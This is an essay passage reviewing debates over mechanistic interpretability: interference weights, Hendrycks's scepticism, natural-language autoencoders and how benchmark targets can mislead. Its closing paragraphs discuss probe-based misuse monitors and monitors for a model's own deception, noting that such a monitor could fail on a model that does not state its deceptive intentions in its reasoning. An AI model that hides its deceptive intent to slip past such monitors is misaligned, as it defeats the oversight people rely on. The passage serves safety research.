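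Anthropic has not given up this kind of research entirely. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) hope to read a network as one reads a computer program, and they explain why even a perfect list of features would not be enough. Features interact through a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two unrelated features can appear strongly connected. Someone reading the weights could mistake this useless connection for part of the algorithm. They study the problem in a one-layer network, which gives some idea of how far the field is from reading a large model this way.

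One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly to choosing research by its expected impact. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would have an impact within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

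The appeal to Newton and Darwin is weak as advice to a funder because it draws only on curiosity-driven projects that succeeded. It would support almost any research programme equally well. Gao's argument is stronger because people can check along the way whether a simple circuit accounts for what the network does.

### The sceptical view

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that mechanistic interpretability will succeed. In 2025 he and Laura Hiscott published an article calling it a "misguided quest". They argued that large networks are complex systems, and that no explanation of such a network may be both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. In his comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the team's change of direction "entirely foreseeable" and noted that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems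 in machine learning safety.

He deserves some credit for taking this position early. Nanda had also become pessimistic by 2025. The podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him that year and summarised his view, saying that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda and Hendrycks seem to agree fairly closely about the prospects of complete reverse engineering, but they differ more about how much value the attempt has produced.

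The tools developers have adopted do not settle this dispute. Developers can use steering directions and probes without reverse-engineering the network, and Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves preferred methods that work with a model's overall representations. Google DeepMind accepts that the Sonnet 4.5 audit was not really mechanistic interpretability, though it thinks researchers from that field were the right people to do it. The success of these tools is evidence against the claim that a model's internals are useless to auditors, but Hendrycks's own claim is weaker than that.

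NLAs are harder for the sceptics to dismiss, because they produce explanations that a person can read. But the explanations describe what an activation contains and reveal little about how the network computed it. Someone could find them useful and still think a full account of the mechanism is out of reach.

### How each kind of target can fail

Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs is a good reason not to trust reconstruction as a measure of progress, but reconstruction can still be useful as a training objective. NLAs are also trained on it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or true. They therefore measured how informative the descriptions were at different stages of training, for example about a user's occupation, and found that they became more informative in all three models tested. The researchers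 needed these separate tests to learn that optimising reconstruction was useful for NLAs.

A benchmark's designers could do the same with any intermediate target, by checking whether methods with better scores also do better at something people want. They would have to repeat the check, because the connection can weaken once researchers optimise for the score. When Claude raised the F1 of SAEs on SynthSAEBench almost to the level of probes, it was unclear whether the SAEs had also improved on real language models.

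Defenders of full understanding can fairly reply to this demand that if a useful application is ten years away, there may be nothing practical to check the score against. Researchers can then at least test whether an explanation predicts the results of experiments not used to produce it. Google DeepMind counts such predictions as proxy tasks, and Gao's emphasis on accurate circuits fits this approach, so the two sides could probably agree on some tests. They would still disagree about how much funding a correct prediction in a one-layer network justifies.

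*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the habit of keeping interpretability tools while judging them by a chosen practical metric. This is most dangerous when a tool can score well without helping anyone understand the model. Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for improving computer programs, search for probe designs with fewer errors, and it found one that beat several designs from earlier work. That is a good result for a misuse monitor, and the researchers tested it on kinds of prompts they had kept out of training. But those prompts could only represent attacks somebody had already thought of, and a more accurate probe doesn't necessarily give a better explanation of what it detects.

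Shortcuts matter more when a monitor is meant to detect the model's own deception. The monitor could score well by detecting intentions that the model also states in its reasoning, then fail on a model that doesn't state them. Benchmark designers could guard against this by separately scoring cases where the transcript shows no sign of deception. They could also keep a method's training procedure unchanged, apply it to the next generation of models, and count any drop in performance as part of the score. Each new model would need a new probe because its activations differ, but nobody could redesign the method after seeing the results.
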